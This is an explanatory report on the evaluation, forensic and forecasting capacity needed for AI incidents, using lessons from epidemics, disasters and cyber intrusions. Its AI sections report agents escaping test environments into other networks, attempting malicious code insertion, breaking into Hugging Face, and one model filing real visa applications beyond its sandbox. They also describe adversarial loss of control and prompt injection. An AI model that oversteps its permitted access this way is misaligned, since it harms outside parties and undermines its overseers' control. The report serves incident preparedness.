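# Evaluation, Forensics and Forecasting Capacity Needed Before an AI Crisis

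## What assessment capacity is and why it takes time to build

Standing assessment capacity is the tools, records, staff and access rights that a company or government keeps ready so that someone can work out what is happening during an AI incident in time to act. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, misuse or failure causes harm or nearly does. Responders want to know what the system did, why it did it, what it can do next and how far the harm may spread.

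AI policy took the idea from older fields. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil, Smith and colleagues drew on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning to ask whether the US government could detect and respond to three emergencies: an AI system escaping human control, foreign theft of a powerful model, and people bypassing a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. These scenarios were hypothetical in 2024, but by 2026 there were real AI incidents to explain. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, opens with AI systems that broke out of test environments into other companies' networks and tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

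### Finding out and stopping

Assessment means finding out what is happening, while response means stopping it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the usual order as detection, verification, response and recovery. It divides response into containment, which halts the incident, and neutralisation, which removes the threat so that the incident does not start again when containment ends. Detection and verification make up assessment, which the paper leaves out of its framework as a separate and very hard problem. Chinese emergency law similarly treats "monitoring and early warning" and "response and rescue" as different phases, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that a Chinese standards committee has adopted the same scheme for AI.

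The same people may read logs and shut systems down in the same hour, but assessment and response have different requirements. People responding to an incident need the authority to act and a kill switch that works. To know whether they should use it, a company also needs records and someone who can interpret them.

At least five decisions depend on assessment. Whether to shut a system down depends on whether the harmful activity is still running and what else would stop if the system did. A recall makes sense if the fault lies in the model, but much less if it lies in one customer's set-up. To warn people, somebody has to know who else is exposed. Attribution means distinguishing between a criminal, a foreign state and a system that acted without anyone directing it. The decision to resume is probably the most demanding because it requires knowing the cause, whereas a team can often stop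 a problem without understanding it.

The right response can depend on the diagnosis. Gruetzemacher separates accidental loss of control, such as when many automated systems interact faster than people can supervise, from adversarial loss of control, where an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. Accidents call for circuit breakers that stop the systems automatically and reset quickly, as in a stock-market halt, while adversarial incidents call for escalating measures that stay in place until somebody has verified that the threat is gone. A team that mistakes an adversarial incident for an accident may switch the systems back on too early.

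Gruetzemacher points to a limit of this argument. Some incidents may unfold faster than people can make decisions, so response has to work even where detection and verification work badly. In those incidents, an automatic stop has to come first, and the assessment informs what happens afterwards.

### The things an investigator examines

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment. Training keeps changing the weights, so a version that misbehaved may no longer exist a few days later unless someone saved a checkpoint of it.

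An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out many steps by itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent's work as a loop in which it gathers context, takes an action, observes the outcome and repeats. The software that runs this loop and executes the actions is called the harness. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the company's own systems and the public internet.

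Each run of an agent can leave a transcript, a record of its inputs, reasoning and actions. The reasoning, called the chain of thought, is the text a model writes before it acts or answers. Writing it improves the model's performance and gives people and monitoring software something to review. Investigators value it highly, but it may not fully explain why the model acted as it did.

### Control incidents, near misses and the rest

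In October 2026 the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test "SI" (super intelligence), their term for what most people still call AI. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* defines the newest kind of incident, a control incident, as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have set those limits to define the task or to keep humans in oversight. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

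The key word in the definition is "uninstructed," which means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take the action. If a criminal hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys it (a prompt injection), the agencies count the action as instructed, and the event is not primarily a control incident. "Significant" is less precisely defined. The agencies leave severity scores to future work, so for now two companies could disagree about whether the same event qualifies.

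A control incident also differs from an ordinary cybersecurity incident because it is defined by its source, an AI system, rather than by its target, which can be any information system or the information on it. An AI agent that breaks into another company's network causes both, but many control incidents can happen without hacking. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a mild example. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there across May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised.

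Other incidents are caused by people. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop in May, proposed two categories. The first covers attacks on the AI system, including model theft. The second covers harm from misuse or malfunction, such as a user getting help with a weapon, a state running a hacking campaign through a provider's accounts, or the system failing in a high-stakes setting. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November notice of the workshop's findings, keeps the same division and adds unintended actions to the second category.

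Failures that spread through many deployed systems fit neither category neatly. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers. They showed that publicly available models, running locally, could power a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and that it could adapt its strategy as it spread. Hundreds of thousands of agent tools were in circulation by the start of 2026.

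For assessment, these kinds of incident differ mainly in who holds the evidence. When an agent misbehaves inside its developer's own test environment, the developer has, or could have kept, every transcript. When someone misuses a model, the provider has account records, but evidence of the person's intentions and of most of the harm is elsewhere. When a thief runs stolen weights on private machines, the developer receives no logs. A worm leaves traces on thousands of computers that belong to different owners.

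At the start of an incident, nobody knows which kind it is. An unauthorised payment looks the same to the bank whether an agent made it unprompted, a hidden command triggered it or an employee set it up. Even the official definition of a control incident can be applied only after someone establishes that nobody gave the instruction, which generally means reading the transcript.

### A timing model

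A simple sum shows where the time goes:

*time to a usable answer = time to notice + time to get access + time to set up tools + time to analyse*

The answer helps with a decision only if this total is shorter than the time until the decision deadline. Both are measured from the start of the incident, which is usually well before anyone notices it.

In a hypothetical case, an agent that handles invoices starts changing suppliers' bank details at one company without being instructed to. Two hundred other companies use the same model for the same job, and all of them make their monthly payments 72 hours after the first change. The developer has to decide before then whether to recall the model.

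| Step (all figures invented) | Nothing prepared | Prepared | What preparation consists of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 96 hours | 6 hours | An automatic alert on changed bank details, where otherwise a supplier complains |
| Get access | 120 hours | 4 hours | A contract that already lets the developer read the customer's transcripts |
| Set up tools | 72 hours | 2 hours | Search software that works on these transcripts, and a copy of the model ready to run |
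| Analyse | 96 hours | 36 hours | Staff who have practised on earlier cases |
| **Total** | **384 hours** | **48 hours** | |

With preparation the developer has an answer a day before the payments go out. Without it, the answer arrives thirteen days after them.

Preparation nearly eliminates three of the four terms. Analysis shrinks much less, because part of the work is understanding something new, and it makes up three quarters of the prepared total. If any one term stays at its unprepared figure while the other three are prepared, the total is between 108 and 164 hours, which is too late in every case. A developer with excellent tools and trained staff but no right to the transcripts would therefore still miss the deadline. If the deadline were two weeks, the unprepared developer would miss it by only 48 hours, and reducing any one term to its prepared figure would be enough to meet it.

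The model is crude. Steps can overlap, so a team could build its tools while the lawyers negotiate, which would save 72 hours in the unprepared case but still leave thirteen days. Answers also vary in certainty, and a rough one at hour 20 might justify warning customers long before the team could support an accusation against anyone. An inexpensive early response can also extend the deadline. If the two hundred companies agree to hold their payments for a day, the developer gains a day for assessment.

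Investigating an AI incident takes detection, access, tools and analysis. In the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, the compromise began on 11 July and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July. METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates advanced models and investigates AI incidents, wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data with automated classifiers, according to the news site The Decoder. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan gave NIST the job of getting AI into the equipment of incident response teams, including "fly-away kits" that a team can take to the scene. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), researchers spent six days on site with over a thousand very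 long transcripts, and had to hand much of the work to AI agents they considered often unreliable.

### Why it cannot all wait

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much a government could improvise. They wrote a library of AI crisis scenarios and assessed whether each government capability was "deployable", meaning that a generally competent government could field it within the scenario's timescale without specific preparation. Only one of the 13 capabilities they rated was deployable. Loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 at once, and they suggest that a government with only some of the capabilities it needs "may effectively hold nothing", much as in the invoice example.

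This evidence is thin. The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, did the rating itself with at most two ratings for each, and calls the results tentative. The list also covers containment and coordination, not just assessment. But the pattern is plausible. Biological and cyber scenarios seemed easier to handle ad hoc, since institutions for them already exist, and the capabilities closest to private AI infrastructure seemed the least available.

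Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at the cloud company Amazon Web Services, takes a similar view. Saul told the NIST workshop that an organisation should prepare for incidents by cataloguing the accounts and keys its software uses, mapping its data flows, documenting how its systems fail, and working out what it can isolate without breaking production. Saul claims that teams that respond well "aren't faster" but did this work earlier. That is a vendor's impression, not a measurement, though it fits the sum, because such teams have dealt with most of the first three terms before an incident begins.

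Mengesha and colleagues cite research by the think tank Chatham House on the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID, where responders built their networks during the crisis. They count this as a warning, but it also shows that relationships can form under pressure, though this takes time. Nobody, however, can recover a transcript or a checkpoint that the system has already discarded.

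A more serious doubt is that governments may prepare for the wrong thing. Influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID. Assessment capacity is probably less exposed to this mistake than a detailed response plan, since the same transcripts and access rights can be used in many different investigations. But it can still be too narrow, as a monitor designed only to detect hacking would have missed the visa applications.

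The useful questions are therefore what must exist in advance because no one can produce it afterwards, or not quickly enough, what a capable team can improvise within days, and who maintains the tools, contracts and trained people through the years when nothing happens. The last question is unsettled in 2026. The American practices are voluntary and mainly address companies, and in Britain Mengesha and colleagues could not find a body responsible for working out, across departments, what the government would need to be able to do in an AI crisis.

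## Models and measurements in epidemics and disasters

Epidemics and disasters offer the longest public record of people trying to understand an emergency as it happens. The record only partly supports the argument, often made by agencies in these fields, that a model has to exist before a crisis because nobody has time to build one during it. Some teams built useful models in a few weeks, and Japan evacuated a region without using the fallout model it had run for 25 years.

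### A projection built during the outbreak

By the end of August 2014, the World Health Organization had counted 3,685 cases of Ebola in West Africa. To help plan the response, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) built a model called EbolaResponse in an Excel spreadsheet. That September, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues used it in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* to project that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015 if neither the response nor people's behaviour changed. They estimated that official counts were missing more than half of all cases, and multiplying by 2.5 to correct for this raised the projection to 1.4 million.

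The spreadsheet sorts patients into three groups. An infectious patient infects an average of 0.02 people a day in a treatment unit, 0.03 at home with precautions such as safe burial, and 0.3 at home without them. Patients are infectious for six days, so someone in the last group infects 1.8 others on average. At the start, about 18% of patients were in the two safer groups, and each patient infected about 1.5 others on average. If 70% were in the safer groups, that average would fall to about 0.65, and the epidemic would shrink roughly as fast as it had grown.

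Meltzer and colleagues checked their first forecasts against the September counts. *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* (Washington and Meltzer, 2015) and *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (CDC, 2015) report later comparisons. None of these figures includes the correction for missed cases.

| Date in 2014 | Country | Projected cases | Reported cases |
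|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Liberia | 2,618 | 2,407 |
| 13 September | Sierra Leone | 1,505 | 1,620 |
| 31 October | Liberia | about 23,000 | 6,525 |
| 27 December | Liberia | about 226,000 | 8,012 |
| 27 December | Sierra Leone | about 7,600 | 9,409 |

The model's forecasts were within 9% about two weeks ahead. Four months ahead, they were too high by a factor of 28 in Liberia and about a fifth too low in Sierra Leone. The epidemic eventually reached 28,616 cases and 11,310 deaths across Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, according to CDC's *2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa* (2016).

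Part of the problem is that small errors in the growth rate compound. Cases have to double about six times to get from the 8,000 projected for the end of September to 550,000 in January. A doubling time one-tenth longer would have lowered a two-week forecast by about 5%, but the January total by about a third. Meltzer and colleagues recognized this weakness and suggested that three months might be a more appropriate limit, but their projection ran nearly five months past their last data.

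The 1.4 million figure described what would happen without a larger response, so it would still be unfair to call it a failed forecast. The same paper called the higher projections "very unlikely" if the promised help arrived. Help did arrive, which makes the projection hard to score. Using the same model, Washington and Meltzer estimated that treatment units and community care together prevented about 9,100 cases in Liberia by the end of October, a little over half of the gap between projected and reported cases. The rest could be due to changes in behaviour that the model did not capture, or to error.

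The most useful results probably did not depend on the projected January total of 1.4 million cases. Meltzer and colleagues found that about 70% of patients had to be in safer settings, and that each 30-day delay in expanding care would roughly triple the number of daily cases at the peak. A health ministry could act on both findings even if it doubted the January total.

By the time researchers set up a proper test of Ebola models, in June 2015, the epidemic had ended in most places, so they used simulated outbreaks. *The RAPIDD Ebola Forecasting Challenge* (Viboud, Sun and colleagues, 2017) compared eight modelling approaches on 140 targets, such as the number of new cases in each of the next four weeks. Teams made predictions at five points in each of four scenarios, with data of differing quality. An average of all eight models predicted weekly cases better than any individual model.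 More complex models were no more accurate, and simple models fitted to recent data gave the best short-term forecasts. Just before a simulated epidemic peaked, estimates of its final size were within 20%. But every team did badly on the fourth scenario, in which a government would most want a forecast, an uncontrolled outbreak with noisy data and a temporary downturn in cases.

### An old influenza model and a new drug trial

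In March 2020, British scientists had more existing work to draw on than CDC had in 2014. On 16 March, Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London published projections of about 510,000 Covid-19 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody took any measures. The group had adapted a simulation it had built for pandemic influenza in the mid-2000s. The program simulates how infection spreads between people in households, schools and workplaces, so users can test the effects of closing schools or isolating the sick.

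A simpler calculation gives almost the same total. The group expected 81% of people to catch the virus and 0.9% of those infected to die, which comes to about 470,000 deaths in a population of 65 million. The simulation also compared policies and their effect on hospitals over time. In the simulation, isolating cases and protecting the elderly still left about 250,000 people dead and intensive care overwhelmed. Britain went into lockdown a week after these results were published.

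The group had reached this conclusion only days before, using a model more than a decade old. Earlier planning had assumed half as much demand for intensive care, and the group revised the figure when data arrived from Italy and British hospitals. Reusing the model also carried over assumptions from influenza. For example, the group set contacts in schools at twice the level elsewhere because that matched how past flu pandemics had spread among children, but nobody yet knew whether Covid-19 spread the same way.

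The model's age also did not mean that anyone had validated it for this use. Ferguson described the code that month as thousands of undocumented lines, written more than 13 years earlier. In 2021 Edeling and colleagues published a test of how the model's 940 inputs affected its results. They found that 19 inputs mattered most and that the simulation could magnify uncertainty in them by up to 300%. This would have been useful to know in March 2020, and researchers could have run the test before the pandemic.

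The RECOVERY trial, which tested Covid-19 treatments in British hospitals, had better earlier work to build on. Peter Horby and Martin Landray at Oxford drafted its protocol on 10 March 2020 and enrolled the first patient nine days later. On 16 June, with over 11,000 patients enrolled, the team announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and by about a fifth among those receiving oxygen.

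The RECOVERY trial's protocol took only nine days, but the trial relied on much older arrangements. The National Health Service (NHS) already had research nurses in its hospitals and records that could show which patients had died. After the 2009 flu pandemic, when many studies had started too late, Britain's health research funder also paid for a set of studies that researchers designed and then put on hold until the next pandemic. Wei Shen Lim, who had planned to test low-dose dexamethasone in severe influenza in one of these studies, joined the RECOVERY team. A separate protocol for collecting data and samples from patients with a new infection had been ready for years, and British researchers activated it in January 2020.

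RECOVERY therefore supports having staff in place before a crisis, rather than having the right document on file. The team wrote a protocol for a new disease in days, but it could not have hired nurses in 175 hospitals that quickly.

### Scoring forecasts every week

The United States instead collected forecasts from anyone who could produce them. CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst opened the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in early April 2020. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* records forecasts from 110 models by May 2022. Every week the hub combined the latest forecasts into one, called an ensemble, and CDC published it.

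The COVID-19 forecasting hub was new, but *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) describes it as building on earlier joint forecasting of influenza, dengue, West Nile virus and Ebola. Because of that work, the teams already knew each other and had agreed on how to submit and score forecasts. The hub could start with few models. Only four teams were submitting usable death forecasts at the end of April 2020, compared with about 41 a week in 2021.

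*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored forecasts of deaths from 28 models over 79 weeks. Forecasts scored better if they gave a narrow range that contained the true number. The baseline was a forecast that deaths would stay at last week's level. The ensemble had 39% less error than this baseline and beat it in every state. Nine of the other models did no better than the baseline, so a government that relied on one team could easily have chosen a poor one.

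Forecasts of deaths four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. Only two teams regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, and their error at that range was 2.9 to 4 times their error at one week. The largest part of that increase in error came from failing to allow for rises in deaths. Over shorter periods too, the models generally forecast too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when they were falling.

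Case forecasts did worse than death forecasts. People test positive well before they die, which should make case forecasts more useful but also makes cases harder to predict. Lopez and colleagues examined 9.7 million case forecasts. The 95% ranges, which should contain the true number 95% of the time, contained it less than half the time as cases rose in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves. CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, the reported numbers fell outside the 95% range in most places, even one week ahead.

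This case complicates the view that forecasts must be validated before they are used. Nobody knew in April 2020 how accurate these forecasts would be. The hub measured their error during the pandemic by keeping every forecast and comparing it with the new counts that arrived each week. The death forecasts passed this test. The case forecasts failed it, which gave CDC the evidence to withdraw them, but by then people had relied on them for over a year.

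### Estimating deaths half an hour after an earthquake

Rescue teams need to leave within hours of an earthquake, but reports from the worst-hit towns often arrive last because the roads and telephone lines are down. The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs a system called PAGER that estimates deaths and economic losses from significant earthquakes anywhere in the world, usually within about 30 minutes.

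PAGER starts with the location, depth and magnitude that seismometers provide. USGS software turns these into a map of how strongly the ground shook, and PAGER lays that over a map of where people live. It then applies a death rate for each level of shaking:

*expected deaths = sum over all shaking levels of (people exposed × death rate at that level)*

The death rate differs by country because some countries' buildings withstand shaking better than others'. USGS seismologists fitted the rates to recorded deaths in past earthquakes. For countries with few past earthquakes, they used data from similar countries. In an invented example, a million people experience severe shaking that kills one in 10,000, and another 200,000 experience violent shaking that kills one in 200. PAGER would estimate 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 deaths.

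The main output is a colour. Green means that the most likely number of deaths is zero, yellow means 1 to 99, orange 100 to 999 and red 1,000 or more. The colours also correspond to a scale of response, from local at yellow to international at red. USGS also gives a probability for each range, based on the method's errors in past earthquakes. The ranges are crude, mostly a factor of ten wide, but aid agencies can decide whether to alert a rescue team without knowing whether an earthquake killed 2,000 people or 3,000.

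The estimate can still be far off if its inputs are wrong. Japan's weather agency first put the March 2011 earthquake at magnitude 7.9 and eventually at 9.0, a difference of about 45 times in energy. PAGER also estimated only deaths from shaking, and over 90% of the people who died that day drowned in the tsunami. Its known error applies to disasters like those in its records, and even a well-tested model can miss most of the deaths in a different kind of disaster.

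### How much oil was leaking

After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, the first public estimate of the leak was 1,000 barrels of oil a day. Within days US officials raised it to 5,000, based largely on how the slick looked from the air. That remained the official figure for about a month. The final estimate, released on 2 August, was 62,000 barrels a day at the start, falling to 53,000 by the time engineers closed the well in July.

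The techniques that produced the better numbers were not new. Engineers who study fluids track small features from one frame of a video to the next to measure the speed of a flow. In this case the sum was:

*oil per day = speed of the plume × area of the opening × share of the plume that is oil*

BP, which owned the well, had cameras on the seabed but did not release any video until 12 May. Within about a day, Steve Wereley, an engineer at Purdue University, had used it to estimate that the well was leaking 70,000 barrels a day, give or take 20%. The government formed an expert group a week later under Marcia McNutt, the director of USGS. Its estimate rose from 12,000–19,000 barrels a day on 27 May to 35,000–60,000 on 15 June, as the group got better video, sonar measurements and pressure readings.

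In terms of the timing model, tools and analysis took days, and access to the video took weeks. A ready-made model of deep-sea leaks would not have helped a team that had no video of the leak. There was no rule that the company had to hand it over, and nobody had the job of asking for it.

The delay had consequences. In late May BP tried to stop the leak by pumping heavy mud into the well, which its engineers thought was unlikely to work if the flow exceeded 15,000 barrels a day. The attempt failed after three days. BP also had a financial reason to prefer a low estimate, since its fines depended on the amount spilled. In 2012 it pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress over its flow estimates. Even the careful estimate was probably not exact. The government put the total at 4.9 million barrels, while a federal judge put it at 4.0 million in 2015.

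### The fallout model at Fukushima

Japan had the kind of tool that advocates of preparation recommend, a computer system called SPEEDI that predicted where radioactive material would travel. The government began developing it after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and had operated it since the mid-1980s. Under the emergency plan, sensors at the plant would measure how much radioactivity was escaping, SPEEDI would combine this with weather forecasts and terrain to map the likely doses, and officials would use the maps to decide whom to evacuate.

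On 11 March 2011 the earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and the data on releases stopped. SPEEDI's operators kept running the model with an assumed release of one unit an hour. The resulting maps could show the direction of the plume but not how dangerous it was. The operators produced maps every hour and sent them to several agencies, but the maps did not reach the prime minister. He ordered the evacuation of a circle around the plant, with a radius of 3 kilometres that night and 20 kilometres by the next evening.

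Some Namie residents moved north-west to the district of Tsushima, outside the evacuation circle. They were still there on 15 March, when the wind carried the heaviest fallout over the district. The government first published a SPEEDI map on 23 March.

Japanese investigators disagreed about whether the maps could have helped. A government committee thought that knowing even the direction of the plume would have helped towns choose when and where to move. A commission appointed by parliament concluded that without release data the maps were not reliable enough to set the first evacuation zones. The country's new nuclear regulator decided in 2014 to stop basing evacuations on SPEEDI and to rely instead on the state of the plant and on measured radiation.

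Both views place the problem outside the model. If the committee was right, the officials who held the maps had no agreed way to get a partial answer to the decision-maker. If the commission was right, the system depended on a data feed that the accident was likely to break, with no adequate substitute. Either way, an exercise that began by switching off the plant's sensors would have exposed the problem years earlier.

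### A survey in three weeks

A British survey may be the best evidence against preparing in advance. In April 2020 nobody knew how many people in Britain had Covid-19, because hardly anyone outside hospitals could get a test. On 23 April the Office for National Statistics (ONS) and the University of Oxford announced a survey that would send workers to people's homes to take swabs. Three weeks later, on 14 May, the ONS published its first estimate, that 148,000 people in England had the virus (with a range of 94,000 to 222,000), or 0.27% of those living outside hospitals and care homes. The survey became one of the most trusted measures of the pandemic in any country.

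Nobody had a Covid infection survey ready, but the ONS had lists of households that had taken part in its earlier surveys and agreed to further contact. It also employed statisticians who knew how to correct for refusals, and the public knew its name. A university without these would have had to find a representative sample of strangers, probably by post, and persuade them to let someone into their homes during a lockdown. Imperial College started another large swab survey that May and found its participants through the NHS's list of registered patients, which is also a permanent national record.

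A response "within weeks" was also too slow to inform the biggest decision, whether Britain should lock down. The first results came more than seven weeks after the lockdown began and about five weeks after first-wave deaths peaked. They could still inform how Britain reopened. A survey that already took swabs for influenza each winter might have been able to add the new virus in February or March, though this is speculation.

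### The American forecasting centre since Covid

The CDC launched the Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics in 2022 to make its pandemic work permanent. The center was meant to forecast outbreaks roughly as a national weather service forecasts storms. It still existed in late 2026, but with less money and probably fewer staff.

CDC's *FY 2026 Operating Plan* shows the budget line shared by the centre and a related data platform falling from $55 million to $30 million in a year. The plan does not show how much of the cut fell on forecasting. CDC also has less room to offset such cuts than it used to. The Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026) explains that Congress wrote the detailed funding tables into law in 2026, whereas earlier tables had mostly been guidance.

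For 2027, the White House has asked Congress to merge the forecasting centre's budget line into a larger one for public health data. CDC's table for that request lists $280 million for the merged line, up from $215 million on a comparable basis. Forecasting could get more money or none, since the centre would no longer have its own budget line.

Emory University reported layoffs at the centre but did not say how many people left. Across CDC, between a quarter and a third of employees had lost their jobs by the end of 2025, according to the Georgia broadcaster GPB (2026).

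In August 2026, the centre was still updating its estimates of whether Covid-19 was growing or shrinking in each state, on CDC's page *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)* (2024). It also offered a simulator for measles outbreaks and forecasts for RSV, another respiratory virus.

Influenza forecasting looks more secure. Outside teams still send CDC weekly flu forecasts, and the agency scores them after each season, most recently in *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (CDC, 2026). The agency's budget for influenza planning did not change in 2026. In November CDC also funded a new flu forecasting centre at the University of Texas at Austin (Yarbrough, *UT Launches New Flu Forecasting Center With Support From CDC*, 2026). Lauren Ancel Meyers, who leads the centre, was one of the many co-authors of the evaluation of Covid death forecasts.

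Unlike rarer threats, flu comes back every winter, so hospitals want forecasts and everyone can see how good they were. *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* notes that researchers mostly hold forecasting contests on seasonal diseases, because contests are hard to organise during an unexpected outbreak. A centre for unexpected outbreaks has fewer results to show in a quiet year. Money for public health emergencies has tended to arrive in large one-off sums after the emergency begins, when it can pay for vaccines and extra staff but not for data that had to be collected earlier.

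### What had to exist early

The case for preparing before a crisis is strongest for data feeds. PAGER needs seismometers that are already running, and the Forecast Hub needed states that were already counting deaths. Good tools and capable people could do little when the feed failed at Fukushima, or when data stayed inside a company in the Gulf. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, a review of 66 modelling publications, found that modellers depended heavily on public data, and that teams using the same data at about the same time still reached different estimates of how fast the disease spread. *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* argues for fast access to total counts, together with detailed records of who infected whom in a smaller number of cases.

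The faster a crisis unfolds, the more forecasters need to know their models' error beforehand. In an epidemic with weekly counts, forecasters can measure their errors as it continues. An earthquake happens once and decisions follow within hours, so models have to be tested on earlier earthquakes. Many AI incidents are likely to resemble earthquakes in this respect. Skipping validation is risky because a model can be badly wrong without warning its users. *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* (King, Domenech de Cellès et al., 2015) shows that common shortcuts, such as fitting a model to the running total of cases, can produce large errors with high confidence. The better methods it recommends take little effort, and modellers can learn them between outbreaks.

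Agreeing in advance on who will use a forecast matters as much as the models or the measurements, though it is easier to arrange. An aid agency knows in advance what a red PAGER alert means, but nobody in the Japanese prime minister's office was expecting an hourly map based on an assumed radioactive release.

The model itself often did not have to be built in advance. CDC's spreadsheet was producing accurate forecasts two weeks ahead within weeks of the decision to build it, and Wereley needed about a day. Sometimes a model is not necessary. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* compared predictions from models and experts of where the disease would spread next during the 2018–20 epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and found that they were about equally good. However, the experts had case reports from each district to work from.

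## Logs and investigators in cyber and transport accidents

People who investigate a computer intrusion or a plane crash usually arrive after the event is over, so they have to work with whatever records somebody was already keeping. Health officials, by contrast, can start counting cases after an outbreak has begun.

### A response team after the first internet worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program from a computer at MIT. Within hours it had reached an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *1988 Morris worm*. Programmers at Berkeley and MIT took copies of the worm apart and had working fixes within about a day. Distributing the fixes was harder because many sites had disconnected from the network for safety and so had lost their email. One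 early message explaining how to stop the worm took more than a day to arrive.

DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that had funded the network, ended up checking fixes and answering questions. Six days after the attack, two of its officials proposed a team that would be on duty around the clock, according to Communications of the ACM. DARPA found a host on 14 November, when its deputy director for research ran into the head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) on 6 December (Claims Journal, 2015). The team later became the CERT Coordination Center, and many countries modelled their own teams on it.

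Like the British infection survey, the twelve-day response shows how fast people can improvise when a suitable institution already exists. But the new team could only help with future worms. It gave victims somewhere to call and someone to compare their reports, but could not supply evidence that their own computers had never recorded.

### An intrusion that one customer could see

In May 2023, hackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China began reading email that Microsoft hosted for governments and companies. They had obtained a signing key, which Microsoft's login system uses to confirm users' identities. The key and a flaw in Microsoft's checks let them forge credentials for almost any mailbox on the service. They got into 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's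 *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

The State Department noticed the intrusion, which Microsoft had missed. The department paid for an expensive licence that included MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailboxes. Its security staff had three years' experience of suspicious mailbox access and had written their own alerts, which compared the programs opening a mailbox with those that normally did. On 16 June one of these alerts, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, fired several times. It had given false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. The log would not have been enough without staff to analyse it, and the Board heard that few organisations did so in any detail.

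In the timing model, the State Department took a month to notice the intrusion, counting from the first known access on 15 May, and three days to confirm it. Other victims had a harder time. Microsoft told the Commerce Department on 23 June that the hackers had taken its data two days earlier. Logs that Microsoft supplied later put the first access at 6 June. Commerce could not check for itself because it did not have the expensive licence needed for fuller logging. Microsoft switched that logging on at once, but it recorded only later activity. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' phones and other devices because Microsoft's early advice wrongly suggested that the hackers were stealing login tokens from those devices.

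Microsoft itself lacked the most important record, a log of the theft. It assigned teams to investigate 46 hypotheses about how the hackers had obtained the key, but nine months later it still did not know. In September 2023 the company announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a snapshot of a failed program's memory. It then realised that it had found no dump containing the key, but did not correct the announcement until the following March. Without knowing the cause, Microsoft's customers could not tell whether the same route was still open or whether the hackers had taken other keys.

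Investigators got one piece of evidence quickly. On 21 June the US government used a legal order to obtain a copy of the disk from a server the hackers had rented from an American company. The copy led the State Department to another compromised account.

### Keeping logs for long enough

In *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, Microsoft promised standard customers many of the logs it had reserved for premium customers. It also doubled the default storage period to 180 days. According to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, federal civilian agencies began to receive the expanded logs in early 2024, after a six-month pilot, whatever licence they held. These logs included the one that had exposed the hackers. Few customers analysed the logs, but the guide to using the new ones that CISA (2025) published in January 2025 should help.

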